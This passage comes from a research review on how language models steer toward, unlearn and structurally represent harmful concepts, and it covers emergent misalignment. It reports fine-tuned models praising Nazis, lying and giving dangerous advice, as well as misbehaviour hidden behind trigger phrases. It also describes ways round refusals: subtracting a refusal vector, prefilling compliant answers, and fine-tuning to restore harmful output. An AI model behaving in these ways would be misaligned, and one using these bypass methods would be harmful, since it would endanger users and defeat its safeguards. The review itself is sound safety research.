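| Darkness | 79.1 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Making up facts | 72.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Professional tone | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

Evil, which the researchers define as trying to harm and manipulate people out of malice, had the lowest score of all 20 concepts on two models and the third lowest on the other. Cooking and the sea, which are neutral subjects, scored much higher.

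How models represent concepts may explain some of this. Robertson and colleagues measured each concept's "granularity", which is how well difference vectors from the same question agree, divided by how well all the vectors agree. High granularity means that the concept's direction changes from one question to the next, so a single average vector fits the individual questions poorly. Concepts with higher granularity generally had lower best scores (r = −0.46), and evil had fairly high granularity on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B.

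But evil was harder to steer than the granularity of its representation would suggest. On all three models, every concept with higher granularity than evil scored better. On Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, darkness had the highest granularity and still scored 81.7.

Refusal training may explain why evil was hard to steer, since all three models were trained as assistants. This explanation is weaker for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 85.6 when the researchers told it to be evil, higher than its score with steering. Evil is also the only clearly malicious concept among the 20, which is too few to show that harm in general is hard to steer.

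Bas and Novak conclude nearly the opposite, describing misaligned behaviours as among the most steerable. Their claim rests largely on comparisons with prompting. For example, hallucination scored more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. A model that resists instructions to misbehave will score poorly when prompted, so steering looks better by comparison. In absolute terms, misalignment scored almost 20 points below personality traits. The misalignment category also includes hallucination and flattery, which are undesirable but have little to do with violence. In Robertson and colleagues' results, making up facts was far easier to steer than evil on all three models.

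Billa's dangerous/safe pair did not respond to steering at all, but neither did natural/artificial or ancient/modern, so its association with danger is probably not the reason. In a separate demonstration, Billa made a vector from harmful and harmless requests to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and subtracted it at layer 13. The model then answered requests about bombs and shoplifting that it had previously refused. The models and tests differed, but a trained reaction to harm can evidently be easy to steer even where the words "dangerous" and "safe" are not.

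Concepts can respond to steering without having emotional weight. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports steering towards 53 mathematical concepts. Steering moved 48 of them in the right direction in a 32-billion-parameter model and 36 in a 7-billion-parameter model. About half would move in the right direction by chance. The researchers measured this from the model's activations as it processed its own text again, so a human reader might not have noticed every change.

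There is no good evidence that harmful or emotional concepts are easier to steer than neutral ones, and malice may be harder to steer in models trained as assistants. To test whether this training is the cause, a researcher could choose several harmful and several neutral subjects with similar directional agreement and granularity, find the best layer for each, and steer both the assistant and the pretrained model it came from. If the harmful subjects were harder to steer in both models, the cause would have to be something about the concepts that these two measures don't capture.

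## Unlearning: why some knowledge is harder to remove

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect disappears when researchers stop adding the vector. Developers might use unlearning to remove a person's phone number, a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a weapon. If models store harmful content differently from other content, dangerous knowledge might be harder or easier to remove than harmless knowledge of the same kind.

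### Forgetting and retaining

Researchers start with a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, give a standard objective that combines the two aims:

loss = average of L_forget over the forget set + α × average of L_retain over the retain set

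Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss. L_retain is usually −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct text, so it rises if the model gets worse at something it should keep. The simplest choice for L_forget is ln P, which falls as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Researchers call this method gradient ascent because it reverses the usual direction of training.

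The number α sets how much the retain set counts in the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on both sets, and an update would cut this to 0.01 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set. If α is 1, the update lowers the loss from 0 to −3.9, so training tends toward it. If α is 20, the update raises the loss from 2.0 to 9.3, so training tends away from it.

Gradient ascent can ruin a model because ln P has no lower limit, so the objective always rewards making the answer even less likely. Krishnan and colleagues also tried SimNPO, which makes smaller updates once the answer is unlikely, and refusal training, which here means teaching the model to reply "I don't know".

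The unlearning objective does not depend on what the text is about. If violent material is harder to remove than cookery, the reason must be how the model learned it or what else the model uses it for.

### How often the model saw a fact

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether facts that appear more often in training are harder to remove. They invented 10,000 people with randomly chosen birthdays, universities, employers and other details, and trained tiny GPT-2 models (20 million to 210 million parameters) from scratch on their biographies. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in differently worded biographies. The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, and the models then scored about 80% on questions about the other half.

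The researchers next tried to remove particular details, such as each person's employer. In the smallest model, gradient ascent cut the question-answering score to below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. But the model could still complete biographies that broke off just before the employer's name, and it scored about 20 percentage points higher on the frequent people. Question answering alone would not have revealed this gap. The two groups differed only in how often they appeared, so frequency is the likely cause.

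Larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept more of the ability to complete the biographies. Refusal training was the only method that showed no effect of frequency, because it removed almost no knowledge. The models learned to answer "I don't know" but still scored at least 98% on completing the biographies.

Krishnan and colleagues then studied real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They counted how often the two parts of each fact appeared close together in that text. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. The researchers compared frequent and infrequent facts about capitals, book authors and a mixture of other subjects. A typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as a typical infrequent one.

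For a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot fewer of the frequent facts. Even when it stopped answering a question about one correctly, it usually still recognised the right answer. The researchers showed it a question with its answer and scored it on the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". On frequent facts, this score never fell below 99%, even where the generated answers had become much worse. Unlearning also damaged the model's ability to answer unrelated questions in its own words, but it hardly changed its scores on tests that compare the probabilities of given answers.

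The experiment on real facts can't isolate the effect of frequency as well as the one on invented biographies. Beijing appears in texts about politics, sport, food and history, so it probably has far more connections to other knowledge in the model than Oranjestad does. Either the repetition or the connections could make facts about Beijing harder to remove.

If frequency in the training data is the cause, violence might be hard to unlearn only because it is so common there. This effect is separate from how far a ban shifts the model's output distribution, measured in relative entropy, which depends on how likely the model is to produce the banned content in a given context. A fact may appear millions of times in the training data even if the model rarely mentions it unless someone asks.

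### Knowledge from fine-tuning

Many unlearning experiments use invented facts. For example, researchers fine-tune an already trained model on biographies of authors who don't exist, then try to remove that information. This is convenient because nobody's privacy is at stake and the researchers know exactly where the model learned the facts. But the model learned them last, in a short period of training, and this affects how easily it loses them.

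Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, tested this with real facts that Llama-3.1-8B had already learned. They made a second version of the model by fine-tuning it on those facts, then used three methods to remove facts about cities from both versions. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1, with the range across the three methods.

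| Version of the model | Rare facts, before | Rare facts, after | Popular facts, before | Popular facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.69 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.77 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts | 0.99 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.94 | 0.21–0.36 |

Unlearning made the pretrained model better at the popular facts it was supposed to forget. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as extra training on familiar material. The fine-tuned model forgot popular facts more thoroughly than rare ones with all three methods, though with more damage to the facts it was meant to keep. The content was the same in both versions, so an extra round of training was enough to reverse which facts seemed harder to remove. These results come from one training strength, and the researchers found that much stronger training destroyed the model's other knowledge as well.

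A related pattern appears when forgetting is only a side effect of training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo-2-7B, when fine-tuned on unrelated chemistry text, lost less of the material that was already familiar to it after pretraining.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the unlearning of invented and real knowledge in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They paired real people and landmarks with invented ones, and added the invented knowledge by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning method and settings, performance on the invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real knowledge declined much more slowly. This happened in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The gap was smaller on average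 across eight methods, partly because some barely worked and others severely damaged the model. These results may not hold for models that handle only text.

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the difference. If a model learned something by fine-tuning, restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning removes it and costs the original model nothing. No earlier version of this kind exists for pretrained knowledge, so the weights have to move somewhere new:

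1. Let γ be how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and let K be the most that this score can change when the weights move by one unit. The weights must then move a distance d of at least γ/K.
2. Assume that moving the weights by d lowers the score on other knowledge by at least (μ/2) × d² − ε × d. Here μ measures how quickly the damage grows, and ε is the most that the other knowledge could initially improve per unit of movement.
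3. If ε is less than μγ/2K, the damage is at least μγ²/2K² − εγ/K, which is always more than zero.

For example, if γ is 2, K is 1, μ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the weights have to move at least 2 units and the other knowledge loses at least 0.8 points. But the second step assumes that the unwanted knowledge is entangled with the other knowledge, which is most of what the argument is supposed to prove. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that the result depends on it.

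The experiments are better evidence than the proof, and they give reason to doubt results from benchmarks that add invented facts by fine-tuning. A method can score well on such a benchmark by undoing a recent change to the weights, but fail to remove knowledge the model acquired throughout pretraining. In some cases, there may be little to undo. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that a multimodal model fine-tuned on one benchmark's invented people had not stored their identities effectively.

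The weakness comes from when and how the model learned the facts, not from the facts being invented. Krishnan and colleagues' biographies were also invented, but the models learned them from the start, and the frequent ones were still hard to remove. A toy safety task that compared real violence with an invented symbol added by fine-tuning would therefore be unfair, because the symbol would probably be easier to remove even if violence had no special status.

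### Entanglement with other knowledge

Knowledge is entangled when a model cannot easily lose one part without losing another. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied this in earlier work on image classifiers, which assign labels such as "cat" or "truck" to pictures. They defined an entanglement score using the classifier's internal activations:

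entanglement = (variance within the retain set + variance within the forget set) / ½ [(retain mean − overall mean)² + (forget mean − overall mean)²]

Suppose each activation were a single number, and the two sets were equal in size, each with a variance of 1. If their means were 4 and 6, the overall mean would be 5 and the entanglement score would be 2. If their means were 0 and 10, the score would be only 0.08, because the sets would hardly overlap. Every unlearning method that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that teach the model wrong labels did especially badly, probably because learning a wrong label for one picture also changes how the model labels similar pictures in the retain set.

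The researchers also found that examples the model had memorised were harder to unlearn with most methods, though easier with the wrong-label methods. This does not support the finding about frequency, because "memorised" has nearly the opposite meaning here. Zhao and colleagues count a picture as memorised if the model labels it correctly only when that picture is in its training data. Such pictures tend to be unusual or mislabelled. A typical photo of a cat has a low memorisation score, because the model would recognise it after training on other cat photos.

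The two experiments also had different goals. Zhao and colleagues wanted to match a model retrained without the forget set. That model would still recognise a typical cat, so leaving the original model unchanged is nearly right for typical pictures. Krishnan and colleagues wanted the model to stop knowing the fact, however many other texts supported it. If a researcher wants a model to forget one collection of violent stories, matching a retrained model is easy, because the retrained model would still know about violence. Making the model unable to describe an injury is a much larger task.

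In language models, too, knowledge is harder to remove when it overlaps with knowledge that should be kept. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that it is hard to remove one fact while keeping others learned from the same passage. *DUSK* (2026) tested nine methods on documents that mixed facts to forget with facts that also appeared in documents to keep. The methods either erased shared facts or failed to remove everything they should have.

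But connections do not always make a fact harder to remove. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how well connected the people and things in them were. Before unlearning, four models answered the better-connected questions more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After the researchers trained the models to give generic answers, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After a form of gradient ascent, the correlations were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the models tended to do worse on better-connected questions.

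Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent updates those weights repeatedly. This would fit the results on images. Connections to other things the model should forget can make removal easier, while connections to things it should keep make removal more damaging. However, the connection score is an imperfect measure of how entangled a fact is, because it depends on how many names the question contains, and extra names also give the model more clues.

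### Keeping the harmless uses of a concept

Removing the whole concept of injury from a model would also damage its harmless uses of that concept. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, such as encryption, surveillance and chemical synthesis. In each pair, one text uses the concept harmfully and the other harmlessly.

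Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both kinds of text, then tried to remove only the harmful uses. An AI judge scored answers to harmful questions for harm and answers to harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. They call the difference between the two scores contextual separation. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU method scrambles the model's activations on the forget set while holding them steady on the retain set.

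| Version of the model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of text | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Original fine-tuned on harmless text only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Original fine-tuned on harmless text and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

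Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers along with most of the helpful ones. RMU did better but reached only half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful texts. It did best on the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, with a separation of 0.53.

Some concepts were much harder to separate than others, and the difficulty depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On Qwen-2.5-3B, surveillance and robotics were among the three hardest concepts for all four methods. Automation was among the three easiest for three of the methods on that model, but among the three hardest for all four on Llama, so difficulty can't be a fixed property of the concept. The methods may agree partly because they all started from the same fine-tuned models and would have inherited their quirks.

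ConceptGuard has the same weakness as benchmarks of invented facts, because the models learned the harmful texts by fine-tuning just before the researchers tried to remove them. It also leaves out the most serious subjects, such as bioterrorism. GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so the fine-tuned models might have told them apart partly by style.

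Kale and Harris always removed the harmful uses and kept the harmless ones. Swapping the two sets would show whether harmfulness affects how hard the knowledge is to remove. If advice on protecting a network proved as hard to remove as advice on breaking into one, the difficulty would come from the overlap between them. The same writer would have to produce both sets of texts to rule out style as an explanation.

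### Whether harmful knowledge is harder to remove

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) offers the closest comparison of hazardous and neutral subjects, because it applied RMU to both. The hazardous subjects were parts of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. The neutral ones were economics, law and physics. RMU removed the hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity but left the model's accuracy on chemistry intact. It also removed knowledge of all three neutral subjects, but substantially damaged knowledge of econometrics and jurisprudence, which the model was meant to keep.

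Hazardous chemistry was therefore harder to remove than economics, while hazardous biology was not. The paper suggests that the differences among the hazardous subjects might come from the subjects themselves or from the data available for unlearning them. The hazardous and neutral tests also used different questions and retain sets. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) has a similar limitation here. It applies the same methods to biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels, but a field of knowledge and a series of novels differ in much more than how harmful they are.

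Comparing degrees of harm within one subject avoids some of these problems. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. It then unlearned hazardous biology in two models and tested them on both the published and the private questions. Accuracy on the private questions was similar to accuracy on the published ones, both before and after unlearning. More dangerous knowledge was apparently no harder to remove, at least among questions that were all fairly dangerous and all about biology.

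No published study of language models seems to compare harmful and harmless knowledge while holding frequency and entanglement fixed, so there is no good evidence that harmfulness itself predicts how hard something is to unlearn. Frequency and fine-tuning have large enough effects to make violence and a neutral subject differ in how hard they are to unlearn, even if harmfulness has no effect.

A researcher could run the missing experiment on a model with public training data, such as OLMo. For example, the harmful facts could be about which household chemicals are poisonous, and the harmless facts about which are used in dyes. The researcher would choose facts that appear equally often in the training text and are equally entangled with what the model should keep. Two recent measures could help check this match before unlearning. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language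 Models* (2025) makes small random changes to the weights and records how much the probability of a text changes. A small change in probability indicates that the text will be hard to remove. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) identifies which connections inside the model a text relies on, and finds that the hard cases depend on deeper layers.

The model should not have had refusal training, because a model that refuses to discuss poisons would appear to lack knowledge about them even before unlearning.

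## Whether models treat harmful content as a category of its own

Besides making a model decline to discuss poisons, refusal training may change the weights behind the answers it is trained to withhold, so that poisons, malware and hate speech share some internal structure that cookery and geography lack. Harm would then be a category of its own in the model, held together by associations from training. A method that removes this category cleanly might fail on a subject the model has not been trained to refuse.

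Researchers have looked for a distinct category of harmful content in models by deleting weights to see which answers disappear. They have also trained models on one kind of bad behaviour to see what else changes.

### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs in order to answer harmful requests. They then pruned those weights, which means setting them to zero. The method works as follows:

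1. Disable the model's refusals and collect its answers to 412 harmful requests.
2. Calculate the loss for each answer, L = −ln P(answer | request), which is high when the model finds the answer unlikely.
3. Give each weight W the score I = W × ∂L/∂W, averaged over all the answers. Here ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I, so a negative score means that the weight helps to produce harmful answers.
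4. Score every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and their answers, this time ignoring the sign, to find the weights that matter for general work.
5. Take the weights with the most negative scores from step 3, leave out any that rank high in step 4, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the weight increases. The weight's score is −0.1. Deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely.

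Orgad and colleagues removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which sharply reduced harmful answers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is only 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Intact models refuse most harmful requests, so to see a difference, the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Llama's harmfulness score in this test fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 68% to 64%.

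The effect was smaller in a harder test that used a separate set of requests and also disabled the models' refusals. Llama's score fell from about 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning. But the choice of weights clearly mattered, since deleting the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and deleting the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harm less.

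### Whether different harms share the same weights

To test whether the weights supported harmful content in general, the researchers pruned weights identified with one type of harmful request and tested the model on another. They removed any request that belonged to both types, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Weights identified with malware requests also supported hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pairing gave a similar result. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

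Trivia is a loose comparison because a trivia question calls for a name or a date, while requests for malware and for hate speech both call for a long piece of writing. Some of the weights that the two harmful tasks share might therefore support long answers rather than harmful content. Leaving out the weights that matter for ordinary instructions should remove much of this problem, but a better-matched control would use harmless requests of the same form, such as a request for a guide to bookbinding.

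Orgad and colleagues also checked whether their method would isolate whatever ability they targeted. They collected the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned the weights that supported those answers. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, so the method could not remove factual knowledge without damaging an unrelated ability.

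A removal method tested only on violence may look precise because harmful answers depend on a small set of weights that matter little for other outputs. On a topic with no such set, the same method could fail, or succeed only by damaging the whole model.

The trivia result does not show that harm is the only separable subject, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge. Factual recall covers thousands of subjects, so it is a poor stand-in for a single arbitrary topic such as hats. The other abilities they tried to prune all concerned harm, such as recognising a harmful request or explaining what was wrong with it, so it is unclear whether pruning would affect hats as it did malware or as it did trivia.

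### How training makes harm separable

Orgad and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and found that most of the separability appeared after the models had already been trained on plenty of text about harm. This suggests that harmful meaning alone doesn't make these weights separable. The table shows how far they could cut the harmfulness score without losing more than ten percentage points of trivia accuracy.

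| Model | Answer started for the model | Refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 57% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95% | 97% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after main pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, after the last stage of pretraining | 78% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after direct preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
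| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 90% | 40% |

The right-hand column is more informative, because pruning can also lower the harmfulness score by making a model refuse more. Disabling refusals removed most of pruning's effect on the OLMo checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, but left most of it on the checkpoint from direct preference optimisation. Mistral's model, which had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembled the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint.

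Pruning worked almost as well on the pretrained Qwen models as on the finished assistants. These pretrained models may only appear to be exceptions, because they already refused or added warnings in 40% to 48% of their answers. Their pretraining text probably contained examples of refusals.

These comparisons suggest learned association, but they don't rule out other explanations. Each later version of OLMo had received more training of every kind, and larger Qwen models were also more separable than small ones. A cleaner test would use direct preference optimisation to teach a model to refuse questions about hats, then try to prune its answers about hats. If pruning removed those answers as easily as instructions for malware, the training would explain the category, rather than the harmfulness of the content.

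A side effect of pruning fits the same explanation. Developers train models to refuse some requests about money, such as those for insider trading. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one apologised first in 73.0% of cases and the larger one in 45.9%. The category therefore seems to follow what models have learned to refuse, and to include related harmless subjects. A method that appears to remove only harmful behaviour may also affect how models answer harmless questions on related subjects, and standard tests of general ability may not reveal this.

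Pruning interfered with producing harmful answers, but it also left much of the underlying knowledge in place. The models could still explain fairly well why a request was harmful. Llama still recognised nearly every harmful request, although it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2% before pruning. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, much of the ability to give harmful answers returned, although some of the new answers had the numbered steps of real instructions but no usable content. Because the knowledge was not erased, the result provides little evidence about whether harmful knowledge is easier to unlearn.

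### Bad code and bad character

Training can also spread harm from one subject to another. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

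*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not cause broad misbehaviour, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is close to the matched control that toy safety tasks usually lack, because the model still learns to write code with security flaws. The request changes what the code means, since an assistant that supplies flawed code for a lesson is helping the user, while one that adds flaws without saying so is betraying them. The code itself is therefore a poor explanation for the broad misbehaviour.

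*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result by adding one instruction to the training examples without changing the answers. When the instruction read "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the trained model misbehaved far less when tested without it. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar-looking one that did not mention errors failed, so the effect depended on what the words meant. The researchers suggest that a fitting instruction makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less.

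Narrow training can also spread habits that have nothing to do with harm, and the same technique can limit the spread. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model went on to use both in unrelated conversations. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Training on insecure code seems distinctive in how far its effects reach, from programming to opinions about Nazis.

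The educational control also has a gap, because the original tests contained no cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found significant misbehaviour when the test questions included such cues. The effect of the educational purpose was therefore at least partly to change when the model misbehaved, rather than whether it could.

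They also turned a harmless subject into a cue by training GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions or to a user who complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had learned to associate fishing with harm, much as refusal training had taught a model to associate filing cabinets with harm.

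### Misbehaviour behind a trigger phrase

The fish recipes were mixed with safe ones, so the model could learn the difference by contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether the contrast was necessary. Saxena trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt included a trigger phrase, an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

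The baseline rate of broad misbehaviour was 9.5% to 23.5%, depending on the model. In the models trained with the trigger phrase, the rate was at most 1.0% when the test questions left the phrase out and 12.2% to 22.8% when they included it. The trigger, a harmless formatting instruction, switched the misbehaviour on and off even though the models had seen nothing else to compare it with.

Containment was weaker in some subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the models misbehaved in 6.25% to 16.25% of answers without the trigger and 21.25% to 40% with it. After training on reckless sports advice, the rates were 1.25% to 2.5% without the trigger and 8.75% to 26.25% with it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return overlap more with general knowledge, which makes the bad advice harder to contain. However, Saxena did not measure this overlap, and the three sets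 of training data may have differed in other ways.

Saxena also argues that the models responded to the meaning of the trigger, because reworded versions still worked. The original instruction about tags gave a rate of 21.8% in one Qwen model, and two rewordings gave 11.2% and 10.0%. In another test, a model had learned to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck", and phrases about a duck quacking or walking worked at least as well. However, the reworded instructions still named the same tags, and the other phrases still mentioned a duck. These results rule out a trigger that depends on the exact wording, but the models could have been responding to a few familiar words without much grasp of their meaning.

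A test of a toy task can miss a behaviour that depends on the wording of the prompt. If a researcher trains a model on injuries using one prompt template and on hats using another, then tests both subjects with a third, the results may differ because of the templates. Using the same templates for both subjects would avoid this.

### Training on harmless but odd material

Harmless training data can sometimes cause emergent misalignment too, which makes it weaker evidence that models treat harm as special. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard test questions. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same settings and just as strongly, had much less effect.

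Nothing in the training data was harmful. Woodruff chose unpopular tastes in art and music because Woodruff had noticed that models with emergent misalignment tended to prefer them. Tan and colleagues report that the instruction about being a malicious, evil assistant also reduced the spread of misalignment from this data. The models may therefore have already associated bad taste with bad character. That would count against the idea that training data must be harmful to cause the effect, but harm could still be a category in the model.

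In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) trained a small version of GPT-4.1 on 200 scatological but correct and harmless answers, such as one about a farmer spreading manure on a field. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers, including advice to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a control model trained on normal answers to the same questions. But the scatological answers were also less likely under the original model. Training loss fell from about 6 to near 1 on the scatological answers and from about 3 to near 1 on the normal ones, so the scatological data had changed the model more.

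A follow-up makes it less likely that oddness is the whole explanation. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) rewrote Bostock's answers in mystical language, in which the manure and the farmer are both forms of one consciousness. The loss started even higher, at about 7, but the model misbehaved less. The answers were still about excrement, so the subject alone does not explain Bostock's result either. Both experiments were small and informal.

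One explanation, from a commenter on Bostock's post, is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning selects among them. Somebody who brings up excrement in every answer is more likely than average to say other unpleasant things, while a mystic is not. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports a result consistent with this explanation. Training on swearing made a model broadly ruder, like a person who swears a lot, but mostly harmless. Introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes another case, in which 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, led a model to identify itself as Adolf Hitler. Each fact was innocuous, but together they pointed to him.

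If this explanation is right, the important property of the training data is the kind of speaker it suggests. A researcher could not tell whether a subject was neutral by checking it for harmful content, because the subject's associations come from everything the model has read. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that what a model learned earlier matters. They used a model's activations on a question before narrow training to partly predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be afterwards.

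These rates also depend on how researchers score the answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that changing the instructions to the AI judge changed the measured rate considerably. For example, some instructions told the judge to discount medical advice that was merely poor. Small differences between harmful and harmless training data are therefore hard to interpret unless the same judge scored both.

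### Comparing unsafe advice with flattery

A more systematic comparison uses two bad habits and measures how far each one spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user excessively. Each model learned the habit in one subject, such as medicine or law, and the researchers then tested it in others. They found that the rates in any two subjects followed roughly this pattern:

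Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The numbers α and β depend on the habit and the pair of subjects. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would give it on about 31% of cookery questions. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the cookery rate would rise to about 54%.

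Flattery spread at least as easily as unsafe advice. A model that had learned to flatter people about legal questions did so at nearly the same rate when they asked about money or sport. So dangerous content is not the only kind that spreads broadly. But flattery is not a neutral habit either, and flattering people about a new subject is a smaller change than going from writing insecure code to praising Nazis.

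The formula also shows why researchers should compare two habits only when the models have learned them equally well. If a model gives unsafe advice on 84% of training questions but flatters on only 50%, unsafe advice could appear to spread further just because the model learned it better.

The most important result for toy tasks comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who compared training only the last three layers of a model with training only the first three. Unsafe advice generally spread less when they trained the last three, even in models that had learned it equally well, but the choice of layers made almost no difference for flattery. A researcher who had tested this method of limiting the spread only on unsafe advice would have expected it to help with flattery too. This is evidence against even the modest form of the structure view, in which a method's advantage on one rule should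 carry over to another. The advantage disappeared rather than reversed, and the experiment covers only two habits, but the models and the training procedure were the same for both.

The form of the task matters too. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. A comparison of harmful and neutral content should therefore keep the test questions equally close in form to the training questions in both conditions.

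### More than one kind of harm

If harm formed a single category inside a model, pruning the weights behind harmful answers should also protect the model from emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning those weights and then fine-tuning the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. The pruning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than pruning weights chosen specifically to reduce it.

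They chose those other weights by fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad advice and finding which weights supported its answers. Deleting them from the original model before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, in most cases even when the fine-tuning used a different kind of bad advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice itself. One set of weights therefore seems to support answers to many kinds of harmful request, and a largely different set seems to help bad behaviour spread from one subject to another.

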